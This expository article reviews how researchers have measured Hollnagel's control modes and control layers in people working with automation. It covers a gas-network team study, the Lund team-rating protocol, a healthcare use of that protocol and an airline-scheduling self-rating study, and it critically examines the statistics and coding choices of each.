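# Measuring control modes and control layers in studies of people working with automation

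## What control modes and control layers are

The contextual control model and the extended control model describe how people working with machines keep a changing situation under control. The contextual control model sorts control into four modes, from scrambled to strategic, according to how orderly and forward-looking the choice of actions is. The extended control model describes several layers of control that run at the same time, from steering a car second by second to choosing where to drive it. Both models come from Erik Hollnagel, who originated cognitive systems engineering with David Woods in the early 1980s. Hollnagel set out the contextual control model in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993). The standard statement of both models is his book with Woods, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005).

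Neither model includes a method of measurement, so researchers who wanted to know which mode a flight crew was in, or which layers its work touched, have had to decide for themselves what to record. Their choices have differed considerably. People now supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human input on each. A measure of control that works in a cockpit might also show how well these supervisors are keeping up.

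### Control as a loop

In both models control is a loop. A person acts on their understanding of the situation, and the action changes the process being controlled, such as an aircraft, a gas network or a car. Outside events change it too. The person gets feedback on the combined effect and uses it to revise their understanding before acting again. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues draw this loop for an airliner's crew in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026) and trace it to the perceptual cycle that the psychologist Ulric Neisser described in 1976.

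The loop includes two kinds of control. Feedback control means acting on what has already happened, as when a gust pushes the car to the left and the driver steers back. Feedforward control means acting on what one expects to happen, as when the driver knows that the road crosses an exposed bridge and slows down before reaching it. Feedback needs no prediction but always comes a little late, while feedforward gives people more time to act, though only if the expectation is right. Most real work mixes the two, and a large part of the difference between good and poor control in these models is whether people still use any feedforward.

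*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, gives a usable definition of being "in control". A driver and car are in control if no unexpected conditions arise, or if they can still avoid unwanted outcomes when such conditions do arise. A surprise by itself is therefore not a loss of control, and a crew that recovers from an engine failure was in control by this definition. This is part of why so many of the studies put people in simulators and then introduce a failure.

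### Why the unit is the person and the machine together

The driver and the car are deliberately one unit in that definition. Hollnagel and Woods call such a unit a joint cognitive system, meaning people and the technology they work with, studied together because together they keep a process under control. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, defines a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to keep things in order. A single person is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using a tool and two people working together are both joint cognitive systems. The system's boundary depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to find out, and Baxter insists that the analyst state that boundary.

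Researchers once tended to study the operator, the machine and the interface between them separately. Hollnagel and colleagues, writing about driving, objected to this because modern cars have automatic functions that sometimes take control and sometimes run in the background alongside the driver's own actions. How easy the car is to control depends on how all of these work together, so measuring only the driver misses some of the control. In a cockpit, the joint system includes the pilot who is flying, the pilot who is monitoring, and the automation.

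The theory assigns a control mode to the joint system of person and automation, which creates a recurring problem for measurement studies. Much of the evidence for that mode comes from the person, because people can answer questions about how much time they felt they had and an autopilot can't.

### The four control modes

Hollnagel's 1993 definitions are based on how far ahead a person looks and what their next action depends on. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues summarise them with examples from control rooms in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001).

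In scrambled control, the operator's choice of next action is unpredictable or random. Most errors happen in this mode, which typically occurs in a sudden emergency that the operator has no experience of, when behaviour becomes impulsive or even panicky.

In opportunistic control, a person chooses the next action based on whatever stands out at the moment, such as an alarm or a flashing light, and falls back on habit. People sometimes work this way deliberately to try out solutions to an unusual problem, which Hollnagel calls explorative control. On video, a deliberate experiment can look much like a helpless guess, which makes the behaviour hard for observers to code.

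In tactical control, the operator uses known rules and procedures to plan a short way ahead, but the options they consider still come directly from the present situation. In strategic control, the operator thinks about higher-level goals, plans for the long term and considers what has to be true before an action can work.

Hollnagel thought of control as a continuous dimension, with the four modes as named regions along it, and expected people to move up and down it as circumstances changed. The main influence on this movement is subjectively available time, which is how much time the operator feels there is to evaluate and act. It depends on the actual time available, how fast the process changes, the person's competence, the organisation's support and the quality of the interface. Competence here covers both the actions a person can carry out and the plans, procedures and rules of thumb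 that guide them.

Stanton and colleagues describe how loss of control can reinforce itself. An operator in scrambled control who takes a wrong action ends up further from the goal with less time left, and so feels even more short of time. A correct action brings the goal nearer, the operator feels there is more time, and control moves back up the scale. They also read the model as predicting that people usually pass through neighbouring modes in order, with an occasional jump between tactical and scrambled, which a study can check.

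The 2005 book condenses the modes into a table with four criteria, and nearly every later attempt at measurement starts from these or from the verbal definitions of 1993. Woltjer and colleagues reproduce the table. In words, it runs as follows:

- Number of goals: an operator in strategic control pursues several goals, and one in tactical control several but a limited set. In opportunistic control there are one or two, which compete, and in scrambled control there is one.
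- Subjectively available time: this is abundant in strategic control, adequate in tactical, just adequate in opportunistic and inadequate in scrambled.
- Evaluation of outcome, or how thoroughly the operator checks what an action did: elaborate in strategic control, detailed in tactical, concrete in opportunistic and rudimentary in scrambled.
- Selection of action: strategic operators choose from models and predictions, tactical ones from plans and experience, opportunistic ones from habit and association, and scrambled ones at random.

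The criteria appear to be older than the table. A lecture slide in TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Cognitive Models* credits a diagram to Hollnagel's 1993 work. The diagram contains all four criteria under slightly different names, such as "determination of outcome" and "choice of next action".

The table describes the modes clearly, but it leaves raters a lot to decide for themselves when they use it for coding. Its entries are adjectives without thresholds, so two raters can agree that an evaluation was careful and still disagree on whether it was "detailed" or "elaborate". It also has no rule for cases where the criteria point to different modes. For example, a bored operator on a quiet night shift may have abundant time but act entirely from habit, which is strategic on one criterion and opportunistic on another. Some criteria are also harder to observe than others. Woltjer and colleagues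 decided not to use the number of goals as a main indicator because they found it difficult to operationalize (turn into something they could record).

Hollnagel called strategic control, the highest of the four modes, the ideal to strive for, and expected it to be more efficient and more robust. Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues argue in *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task* that the mode has to suit the context. In their view, someone who misjudges the time available may attempt a more ambitious mode than they have time to carry out, and do worse as a result. This seems right, and it means researchers need to measure mode and performance separately. If they define the mode by how well things went, they can no longer ask whether it affects performance.

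### The four control layers

The contextual control model describes a single control loop, but work usually involves more than one. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate this with driving, which earlier models had often divided into levels. John Michon, for example, distinguished planning, manoeuvring and operating the controls, and wanted a model to include a mechanism that switches control between levels at the right time. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that switching puts control on only one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold the car in its lane, overtake a lorry and monitor the fuel gauge and the clock all at once. They therefore let the loops run in parallel, each with the same basic cycle but its own pace.

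The usual version has four layers. The table shows what each layer covers when a driver is travelling to a ten o'clock appointment across the county. It also lists the attention each layer requires and its duration, as Hollnagel and colleagues give them for driving.

| Control layer | On the way to the appointment | Kind of control | Attention it takes | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Deciding to be there by ten, and whether speed or comfort matters more | Feedforward | High, concentrated | Minutes, mostly before setting off |
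| Monitoring | Keeping track of location, fuel, road signs, traffic and hazards | Both | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | Ten minutes to the whole trip |
| Regulating | Choosing a speed, a lane and a gap; overtaking | Mostly feedback, some anticipation | High for uncommon manoeuvres | One second to one minute |
| Tracking | Holding that speed, gap and lane position | Feedback | None in a skilled driver | Under a second, repeated continuously |

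Goals and plans pass down through the layers and feedback mostly passes up. Suppose a phone call moves the appointment to a quarter to ten, which changes the goal at the targeting layer. The driver then looks for a quicker route (monitoring), accepts a higher speed and tighter gaps (regulating), and has less margin in every small correction of the wheel (tracking). Hollnagel and colleagues use this kind of case, a new arrival time or destination, to explain how riskier manoeuvres can begin with a change of goal rather than a fault in the driving. A disturbance can also travel up the layers. The car skids, a safety system cuts in, the driver settles on a lower speed, and after a mile or two the driver realises that arriving by a quarter to ten is no longer possible.

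Effective control means control on all the layers at once. A driver who stays perfectly in the middle of the lane but has missed the exit has kept control on one layer and lost it on another. Hollnagel and colleagues make a related distinction between driving well and reaching the intended destination, and a measure of lane-keeping assesses only the driving.

There is no deep reason for having four layers. Hollnagel and Woods write that assuming several layers is crucial to the approach but the exact number is not, and Woltjer and colleagues tried versions with three and five before settling on four. This flexibility is reasonable for a theory, but it makes studies harder to compare. If one team codes with four layers and another with five, a finding such as "the crew spent little time on the upper layers" may not mean the same thing in both.

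### A mode is not a layer

The two models are easy to confuse, partly because Hollnagel and colleagues introduce tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting as four "modes or levels" of control. The terms have since taken on separate meanings, and the difference determines how to measure them.

A control mode describes how well ordered control is over a stretch of time. A joint system engaged in one activity has one mode at a time, perhaps with gradations between modes, so its modes can be recorded as a single line that rises and falls. Control layers describe which kinds of control activity are going on. Several layers are active at once, so a record of them needs a parallel line for each layer.

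Control modes and control layers therefore can't stand in for each other. When the driver is late and lost, all four layers may be busy: she is reconsidering whether to go at all, reading signs, changing lanes and steering. Yet if she takes each turning because it looks familiar, her mode is opportunistic. On a quiet motorway, she might do little visible work on the targeting layer for an hour because she set the goal sensibly before leaving, and her control could still be strategic. Activity on an upper layer is at most weak evidence of a forward-looking mode.

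### What a measurement has to settle

Anyone who turns either model into data has to fix three things before starting, and the answers shape the results.

Studies differ in the unit of time to which they assign a mode. Stanton and colleagues gave a mode to each minute of a team's work, Woltjer and colleagues gave one to each phase of a flight, and Feigh and colleagues asked people which mode they had used for most of a task. A long unit hides the changes of mode that the theory predicts, and a very short one may contain too little behaviour to judge the mode. For layers, the natural unit is a single remark or action, because a fixed interval will usually contain several layers at once.

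Researchers also have to decide who or what to code. They could give a team of four one shared mode or code each member separately. For layers, the most important choice is whether to code the machine. When an autopilot holds the heading, it does the tracking, so a researcher who codes only the people will find the tracking layer nearly empty.

Subjectively available time is a feeling, so an observer has to infer it from how people talk and act, or ask them. But a person in scrambled control can't easily stop to report how much time they feel they have, and may remember it differently an hour later.

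To get around these problems, some researchers train raters to assign modes from video and audio recordings. Others have operators rate themselves or think aloud as they work. Still others infer the mode from indirect signs such as computer logs, the timing of actions, brain signals or a score of the working conditions. CREAM, Hollnagel's own method for estimating human error, uses such a score. To study layers, researchers usually transcribe what people and machines do, in a simulator or during ordinary work in the field, and code each activity into a layer.

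## Rating a team's control mode from recordings

The most direct way to identify a team's control mode is to have a trained person judge it from recordings. Researchers film the team and record its talk, divide the recording into equal intervals, and assign one of the four modes to each interval. They can then add up how long the team spent in each mode and count its moves from one mode to another.

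When a recording is divided into intervals, one label has to cover everything in each interval. Suppose a team plans calmly for half a minute and then panics for half a minute. A rater with one label for the whole minute may choose opportunistic control, which lies between tactical and scrambled, although the team never worked that way. The record then shows two steps down where there was one sudden drop. A rater can also miss a mode, since a team that passes through opportunistic control in ten seconds on its way to scrambled control will seem to have skipped it. These errors have little effect on the total time recorded in each mode, but they can badly distort the count of moves between modes.

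### Twenty-four teams and a gas network

Stanton and colleagues used this method in what they considered the first independent test of the contextual control model. They put 96 people into 24 teams of four. Most were students, and about half had no engineering experience. After an hour's training, each team ran a simulated gas network for about an hour.

Each member looked after one area of the network (north, south, east or west) and had to keep the pressure in its pipes between 10 and 38 bar, ideally close to 10. Members found out about changes in customer demand only after they had happened. A member could cover a shortfall with gas stored in the pipes or in a holder (a storage tank), or open a regulator to take in more. But changing the total flow into the network carried a heavy financial penalty, so the best solution was usually for one area to take less gas while another took more.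 Members could act alone, but teams that planned together would do better.

The experiment had four conditions with six teams in each. Half the teams sat together, and the other half worked in separate places with a video link and telephones. Half used a realistic display, a three-dimensional picture of the regulator, pipes, holder and customers. The rest used an abstract display that reduced the network to six quantities, drawn as the corners of a hexagon. A regular green hexagon marked the best possible state, and a red one showed the state the system predicted, so a lopsided red hexagon indicated a predicted problem.

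One researcher then watched the tapes and gave each minute a mode, and a second researcher's codes for three of the tapes correlated strongly with the first's. To compare the conditions, Stanton and colleagues used a test that ranks the teams in two conditions against each other. They found five differences:

- Teams that sat together, with either display, spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the abstract display.
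- Teams that sat together, again with either display, spent less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the realistic display.
- Among the separated teams, those with the abstract display spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the realistic one.

Separation seems to have harmed control with both displays, though in different ways. The abstract display gave members less to search through, which should have left them time to plan. But separated members mostly worked alone and reacted if the red hexagon went badly out of shape after the first few steps. Stanton and colleagues call this a typical example of opportunistic control. The display made no significant difference to teams that sat together, and no two conditions differed significantly in strategic control.

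The statistics are weaker than they look. Stanton and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons but don't state how many. Six pairs of conditions and four modes make 24 comparisons, so a full correction would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0021. With six teams against six, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 2 in 924, or about 0.0022, so no difference could have passed a full correction. The pattern is more convincing than any single p-value, because four of the five differences compare teams together with teams apart, and all four favour being together.

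The chart of average times also has a fifth category, "no interaction", which the description of the coding doesn't mention. It presumably covers the minutes in which nobody said anything the rater could code. At the start of some sessions, separated teams went several minutes without speaking. Silence is poor evidence of a mode, because four people who have each quietly worked out a plan look much like four people who are stuck. A minute counted as "no interaction" also can't count as tactical. If separated teams had more of these minutes, as seems likely, then being apart reduced the visible evidence of planning, and perhaps the planning itself. The rater could also tell from the recordings whether a team was together, so the ratings weren't blind to that condition.

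Teams that sat together had both better control modes and generally better results, but this comparison is between groups of teams. The results come from *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, a companion study published in 2003, in which Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues scored what appear to be the same 24 teams on how much their networks cost to run and how many control actions they took. In their analysis of the modes, Stanton and colleagues don't relate each team's time in a mode to its own costs. The closest they come is a remark that the best team sat together, used the abstract display, and was constantly planning, evaluating and giving feedback.

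### Do teams move only between neighbouring modes?

Stanton and colleagues also tested the prediction that teams pass through neighbouring modes in order. They counted every change of mode across the 24 teams. Their figures did not include the row and column totals shown here.

| From | To strategic | To tactical | To opportunistic | To scrambled | All moves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | – | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
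| Tactical | 5 | – | 87 | 3 | 95 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 77 | – | 44 | 121 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 45 | – | 45 |
| All moves in | 5 | 94 | 134 | 47 | 280 |

Only five of the 280 moves skipped a mode. Two went straight from strategic to opportunistic control, and three went from tactical to scrambled. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the moves matched the model's predictions.

The teams skipped a mode five times, far fewer than chance would produce by a rough calculation that isn't in the original study. Many moves would land on a neighbouring mode by chance, because opportunistic control, which teams entered most often, is next to both tactical and scrambled control. The calculation assumes that the next mode depends only on how often teams entered each of the other three. For moves out of tactical control, those counts are 5 for strategic, 134 for opportunistic and 47 for scrambled,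 so 47 of every 186 moves would skip to scrambled control. That makes 24 of the 95 moves out of tactical control, but the teams made only 3 such skips. The same calculation gives about 12.5 skips out of strategic control, 4 out of opportunistic and 19 out of scrambled, or about 60 in all. A stricter version, which forces the chance table to have the same row and column totals as the real one, gives about 38.

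Stanton and colleagues introduce the model as allowing an occasional jump between tactical and scrambled control, but in their results they count the three jumps of this kind as contrary to it. If these jumps are allowed, only two exceptions remain. The test also becomes easier to pass, because about 42 of the 60 skips expected by chance are jumps of this kind. The fair comparison is then 2 skips against about 18 expected by chance, so the teams' moves were still much more orderly than chance.

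The orderly moves between modes support an ordered scale, but not four distinct states. If someone sorted hourly temperatures into cold, cool, warm and hot, nearly every change would be to a neighbouring band because temperature rarely jumps, and the same would be true with three bands or seven. Any quality of teamwork that changes gradually, such as how hurried people sound, would produce a table like this one if it were divided into four levels. This is consistent with Hollnagel's view of control as continuous, but it means the table can't show that the boundaries are in the right places. Better evidence would be behaviour that bunches into four groups with gaps between them, or raters with a finer scale who still use only four parts of it.

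Some of the order may also come from the rater. Someone who has just coded one minute as "tactical", and who knows that the theory predicts gradual change, may hesitate to code the next as "scrambled". Shuffling the minutes before coding would remove this influence, but it would also remove context the rater needs. Stanton and colleagues don't report trying it. They suggest that "the vagaries of the categorisation scheme" might explain why no team moved directly between strategic and scrambled control, or that the situation never changed fast enough. The speed of change matters because Hollnagel expected scrambled control mainly in sudden emergencies, and fluctuating gas demand is a mild test of that.

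The table also qualifies their conclusion that control didn't simply deteriorate during the session, since teams moved back up as well as down. That holds for the lower three modes. Teams left scrambled control 45 times, always for opportunistic, and moved up from opportunistic to tactical 77 times. But they left strategic control 19 times and moved into it from another mode only 5 times. The table leaves out silent spells, so in at least 14 cases a team must have started out in strategic control, either at the beginning of the session or after a silence. Teams seem to have done their long-range thinking early and rarely returned to it.

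### From one overall judgement to a scoring rule

Stanton and colleagues relied on a trained person's overall judgement of each minute, and they publish no rules for making it beyond the definitions of the modes. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden faced the same difficulty when they inferred control modes from how teams worked together during emergencies on a simulated ship's bridge, a study described in *Escalation* (Bergström, 2012). Teams of civil crisis managers tried to weigh all the information together and decide by consensus, and ended up in scrambled control when events sped up. Teams with seafaring experience left the decisions to the captain, who couldn't keep up, so they slipped from tactical to opportunistic control. Students of shipping and air traffic control did best. They agreed on explicit goals, kept updating them, and stayed in tactical control, with moments that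 looked strategic.

These readings are plausible, but each covers a whole way of working, so another observer would have little basis for checking them. Bergström concluded that the approach needed a better method of analysis. Palmqvist developed one in a master's report, *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (2010). The fullest account is a journal article with the same title by Lindbom (the same person as Palmqvist), Bergström and Henriqson (2012).

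The Lund protocol breaks the judgement into small questions and calculates the mode from the answers. Lindbom and colleagues wanted to avoid rating scales with words like "thoroughly" and "effective", which each evaluator has to interpret. They also wanted to assess the team as a whole, whereas the usual methods rate individual members' behaviour.

They began by sorting the signs of control into those that an observer can see and those that an observer can't. Information seeking, comparing alternatives, following a procedure and being interrupted by something like an alarm went into the first group. The second group contained the number of goals, subjectively available time, the evaluation of outcomes, the available plans and the way the team selects its actions. This division seems sensible for a team that talks as it works, though it would probably fall elsewhere for a single operator at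 a screen. The evaluator watches the recording in five-minute intervals and codes the four visible signs with this key:

| What the evaluator looks for | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | None | Only what the moment requires | For now and later, from a limited set of sources | For now and later, from every available source |
| Comparing alternatives | No alternatives | Accepts the first one | Evaluates them | Evaluates them |
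| Following a general procedure | No | No | Yes | No |
| A strong signal interrupts ongoing plans | No | Yes | No | No |

The evaluator can also mark any of the four as "not observed". Before the session, someone has to list the information sources and procedures available to the team, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the team used a limited set of sources or all of them. The key may not have been fully settled, since Bergström prints a version in which an interruption also fits strategic control.

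A questionnaire covers what the observer can't see. After the session, the team members answer eight questions, first alone and then together, such as whether they had enough time, whether they could predict how the situation would develop and whether they evaluated the results of their actions. Only the joint answers count towards the mode. The individual round is meant to bring out disagreements and get everyone thinking before the team discussion. The evaluator adds a ninth item by counting the goals the team stated aloud on the recording. The team answers the questions for each of two or three periods of the session, so one set of answers can apply to many consecutive five-minute intervals.

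An answer that fits one control mode gives that mode one point, and an answer that fits two or three modes splits the point between them. For each mode, the evaluator divides the observation points by four and the questionnaire points by nine, so that the longer questionnaire doesn't outweigh the observations, and adds the two results. The team's rating is the mode with the highest total, and a tie counts as a level between the tied modes.

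### How much one judgement can change

Lindbom and colleagues work through two neighbouring intervals from a plane crash exercise. From minute 25 to minute 30, the team looked up other organisations' resources only because the officer in charge asked, and it sent more rescue units without discussing alternatives. Both actions count as opportunistic. The team also used the staff tools its training recommended, which counts as tactical. With the questionnaire added, the totals were 0.92 for opportunistic control, 0.45 for tactical, 0.31 for scrambled and 0.05 for strategic.

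In the next five minutes, information stopped flowing properly within the team and the evaluator recorded that nobody was seeking any, which counts as scrambled. The team was still using its staff tools. The evaluator couldn't observe the other two signs, and the questionnaire answers hadn't changed. Scrambled control now scored 0.56, against 0.45 for tactical and 0.42 for opportunistic, so the record shows the team losing control.

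But Lindbom and colleagues had trouble telling "no information seeking" from "not observed". They chose the first when people waited passively for information and the second when people were busy with other tasks. If the evaluator had marked "not observed" in that interval, the score for scrambled control would have dropped by a quarter of a point to 0.31, and tactical control would have scored highest with 0.45. That one difficult judgment would have changed the rating of the same five minutes of work by two steps on the scale.

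The scoring also makes it hard for a team to be rated as strategic, because following a learned procedure counts only towards tactical control. Under the published key, a team that did everything in the most forward-looking way but also followed its procedures would score the same for tactical and strategic control. To be rated purely strategic, it would have to work without its procedures. This fits Hollnagel's definitions, but experienced professionals often follow procedures because they have thought well ahead, and the protocol does not easily distinguish them from people who follow procedures because they don't know what else to do.

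### The trial with fire officers

Lindbom and colleagues tried the protocol in May 2010 with 22 fire officers on a course at a Swedish college for the rescue services. The officers were experienced at commanding on the scene of an accident but new to staff work, in which a team at a remote headquarters supports the commander on the scene. They formed two groups of eleven, and each group did two exercises. The first was the plane crash, with 85 passengers in a remote area near a lake, and took about an hour. The second was an accident on a motorway exit involving a lorry carrying hazardous goods, and took about two hours. Exercise staff played the people on the scene, including the officer in charge, and communicated by telephone and radio. The groups didn't get a list of objectives at the start. The officer in charge brought up the objectives and the information needed as the session went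 on, but a team that thought ahead could foresee and plan for them.

In the plane crash exercise, Group 1 fluctuated around opportunistic control. It fell into scrambled control three times, for five minutes each, and reached tactical control once. Group 2 stayed in tactical control throughout. In the lorry exercise, both groups were mostly in tactical control. Group 1 was between tactical and opportunistic control for two intervals, and Group 2 was between tactical and strategic control for one.

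The ratings agreed with the views of people at the exercises. The teams felt they had done better the second time, and the instructors agreed and generally rated Group 2 above Group 1. Lindbom and colleagues took this as a sign that the protocol reflects reality and gives comparable results, but they called for a test of agreement between raters and a study linking control to outcomes such as mission success.

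The agreement is less impressive given how the trial was run. Almost all the variation comes from Group 1's plane-crash session, the only one with a questionnaire in English. The officers struggled to understand it, and someone had to translate the questions on the spot. Since the questionnaire can count as much as the observation, some of Group 1's poor score may come from the language. In the second exercise, the instructors debriefed the teams before they answered the questionnaire, so the ratings may partly reflect the instructors' opinion. The staff running the exercise also raised the pressure whenever a team was coping well, so the groups didn't face quite the same test and their scores are harder to compare. This probably made Group 2's task harder and its advantage look smaller than it was.

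It isn't obvious that a higher control mode means better performance. Lindbom and colleagues say that Hollnagel and Woods don't prefer any mode, and they present the protocol as a way to avoid labelling teams good or poor. But they also number the modes from one to four, with four for "high control", and look for drops and recoveries. Bergström acknowledges that the protocol matches the instructors' ranking only if "better" means a higher and more stable mode, which isn't obvious from the model. He adds that the sample is too small to give more than an indication.

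They also claim that the trial supports the model, because losing control in an emergency corresponded to opportunistic or scrambled control. This is nearly circular, since a team was judged to have lost control when its mode dropped, so it was bound to end up in one of the lower modes. One team in the trial did fall directly from tactical to scrambled control, the jump that Stanton's group were undecided about. But with five-minute intervals, the team could easily have passed through opportunistic control on the way.

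Lindbom and colleagues chose five-minute intervals to catch changes of mode while still giving a team time to seek information, compare options and follow a procedure. They also redrew all four sessions with ten-minute intervals and printed the two versions side by side, but did not say which length is better. The gas network study suggests that even five minutes is long. It recorded 280 changes of mode, about 12 per team in roughly an hour, so a mode lasted about five minutes on average and many must have been shorter. Five-minute intervals would probably have missed many of these changes, though teams on other tasks may change mode more slowly.

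Lindbom and colleagues also report practical problems. With eleven people spread over several rooms, they needed two cameras and three voice recorders, and synchronising and analysing the recordings took a long time. They recommend using the protocol with teams in one room, or two at most. The questions about goals worked badly because the teams rarely stated any. When a team said it worked towards goals but named none, the evaluators had to decide which control mode zero goals indicated, and they chose scrambled control. The teams also often left the question about comparing alternatives blank or answered "don't know", perhaps because their job was to offer the commander options and not to choose between them.

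### Using the protocol in healthcare

After the trial, it was still unclear whether the protocol would work outside the fire service. Berglund (2012), in *Assessing team performance in healthcare team training*, a medical degree project that Bergström co-supervised, tried it in courses where healthcare professionals practised emergencies. He ran a pilot study first so that he could change the protocol before the main study. He found the results consistent with the contextual control model and concluded that the protocol could work in healthcare, but that its remaining limitations needed further research.

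His main observation was that the teams relied largely on procedures and guidelines in emergencies. That is believable, since healthcare staff train for many emergencies with set routines. The protocol is also best at detecting reliance on procedures, because following a procedure counts only towards tactical control. A resuscitation team that follows its guideline but misses an unusual cause would score the same on that item as one that considered the cause and ruled it out. The items on information seeking and comparing alternatives might distinguish the two teams, but only if they think aloud.

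Bergström describes the longer-term aim of the healthcare work as a version simple enough for instructors to use during a scenario and in the debriefing. Lindbom and colleagues had suggested something similar for an experienced evaluator watching a team in a single room. Live scoring would save hours of video analysis. But unless someone also records the session, nobody can later check a difficult judgement, such as whether a quiet team had stopped seeking information or was just busy.

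## Asking operators: self-ratings and thinking aloud

Members of a silent team usually know whether they are thinking or stuck, but an observer can't tell by watching them. It is therefore useful to ask operators about parts of control that a camera doesn't record, such as how much time they felt they had or how many goals they were pursuing. They can rate their own control after a task, as in the Lund group's questionnaire, or describe their thoughts while they work or soon afterwards. Both methods depend on people knowing what their control was like, and they know some parts of it much better than others.

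### Rating one's own control mode

In 2005, Feigh and colleagues tried a very direct form of self-rating. They explained the four modes to people and then asked which one they had used. The participants were 16 undergraduates with no experience of airline scheduling (though the paper lists 12 men and 5 women, which makes 17). Each managed a small airline with four aircraft, four airports and 12 to 16 flights. When something such as bad weather or an unexpected repair disrupted the schedule, the student had to rearrange the flights to strand as few passengers as possible.

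After a practice run, each student did four runs with time limits of 3, 8, 13 and 18 minutes, in an order that varied between students. They then did a final run of eight minutes. Two minutes into it, the experimenters announced that an aircraft had to divert to another airport because of a bomb threat.

At the end of each run, the students marked the mode they had used for most of the task on a scale from 1 to 10, with scrambled control at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10. They also reported whether they had changed mode during the run. They then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the task felt), effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did.

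A ten-point scale suits Hollnagel's idea that control is continuous, because a student can place themselves between two modes by answering 5 or 6. But its even spacing treats the distance from scrambled to opportunistic control as equal to the distance from tactical to strategic, and the theory doesn't specify those distances. Any analysis that averages the ratings depends on the assumption of equal distances.

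Students generally rated their control as more strategic when they had more time, but the rise wasn't steady. Ratings after the three-minute runs differed significantly from those after the 13-minute (p = 0.017) and 18-minute runs (p = 0.007), and no other pair of time limits differed significantly. The disruption a student faced also affected the rating. The scale can therefore distinguish a very short time limit from a generous one, but there is little sign that it can distinguish the limits in between.

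The relation between mode and workload is harder to determine because Feigh and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In their results, they report that ratings of frustration, self-rated performance and temporal demand helped to predict the self-rated mode, but in their discussion they name only the first two. The difference matters because temporal demand is the questionnaire item closest to subjectively available time, which the model treats as the main influence on the mode. If feeling rushed had no connection with the mode, the ratings would be hard to reconcile with the theory, but a strong connection would make it harder to argue, as Feigh and colleagues do, that control modes are more than a direct consequence of workload.

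Feigh and colleagues scored the students' solutions from 1 (best) to 6 (invalid or incomplete). An overall comparison found no significant difference in scores between the modes that students reported. Among pairs of modes, only scrambled and opportunistic control differed (p = 0.033). Correcting for the six possible pairs of the four modes would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, so this difference could easily be chance. The test also assumes that each group is made up of different people, but the same students supplied ratings in run after run. They conclude that the self-ratings had a significant relationship with performance, which is a generous reading of these results.

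### What a rating might really record

Ericsson and Simon (1980) offered an explanation of why a rating like this can go wrong. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, they argued that people can report information they paid attention to at the time. When asked about something they never attended to, people will often still answer, but they have to infer the answer instead of remembering it. A fixed set of answers makes this worse, because researchers can't tell which replies came from memory.

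They use subgoals, the intermediate steps in solving a problem, to illustrate the difficulty. If an experimenter asks whether someone used a particular subgoal and the person says yes, the answer is weak evidence, because they could have said yes without remembering anything. The evidence is better if the person names the subgoal when asked whether they used any, and stronger still if they mention it without being asked about subgoals.

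The mode scale resembles the weakest of these questions. A student who runs out of time after three minutes and then reads a description of scrambled control can work out that this was probably her mode without recalling how she chose a single action. Anyone who knew the time limit and the result could make the same guess. Ericsson and Simon cite a well-known review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explaining their own behaviour were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it. Researchers could therefore check self-rated modes by giving other people only the time limit and the outcome of each run and asking them to guess the rating. If the guesses came close, the ratings would add very little to what the researchers already knew.

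The same worry applies to the link between control mode and workload ratings. Students rated their control, frustration and performance together, just after handing in a solution. A student annoyed by a bad result may remember the whole run as more chaotic than it was.

In the run with the bomb threat, 10 of the 16 students reported that they had changed mode, but this result is ambiguous. They may have changed mode because the context changed, as Hollnagel's view predicts, or they may have answered yes because they were asked whether their way of working had changed just after an unexpected bomb threat. When Feigh and colleagues tested the effect of the diversion on its own, they found no significant difference in the self-rated mode or in the size of the reported change. A broader analysis that also included the time limit and the students' use of extra information did find an effect on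 the mode. The diversion made the students feel more rushed, more mentally loaded and more frustrated, but it had no significant effect on the quality of their solutions.

Like a long coding interval, the question about "most of the task" can miss short changes in mode. If an operator panicked for one minute of an eight-minute run, only the answer to the yes-or-no question about changing mode could show it.

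Ericsson and Simon point to a better way of asking, the critical incident technique, in which interviewers ask about one specific event. For example, interviewers asked pilots back from combat to think of an occasion when they felt strong vertigo and describe what they "saw, heard, or felt". To study control modes, a researcher could ask the student what she was about to do when the diversion came and what she did next. The researcher would then have to decide which mode she was in, which takes longer but keeps the theory from influencing her answer.

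Researchers can also ask operators more directly how long a task felt. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Perceived Time as a Measure of Mental Workload*, studied the ratio of a task's perceived duration to its actual duration. This ratio is easy to collect and doesn't require anyone to understand control modes. But it measures how long the work felt, while subjectively available time is how much time seems to be left. An absorbed operator may feel that ten minutes of work took only five and still believe, correctly, that there is plenty of time left.

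### The mode that fits the time

Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton (2004) concluded from a dynamic task that time pressure pushes people into worse control modes, which worsens their performance. Feigh and colleagues' later argument that the mode has to suit the context qualifies this finding, because they thought that too ambitious a mode could also lower performance.

Their evidence for this is the pattern of poor solutions. Many came from students who reported scrambled control, as expected, but many also came from students who reported tactical control in the 3- and 13-minute runs or opportunistic control in the 8-minute runs. Feigh and colleagues suggest that some students attempted more than the time allowed.

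That explanation works well for tactical control when students had three minutes. It is less clear why tactical control should be too ambitious with 13 minutes, or why opportunistic control should fail with eight. If the answer is that the opportunistic students weren't ambitious enough, then any bad result can be counted as a mismatch, through either too much ambition or too little. To test the idea, a researcher has to decide which mode fits which conditions before looking at the results, or measure the fit separately.

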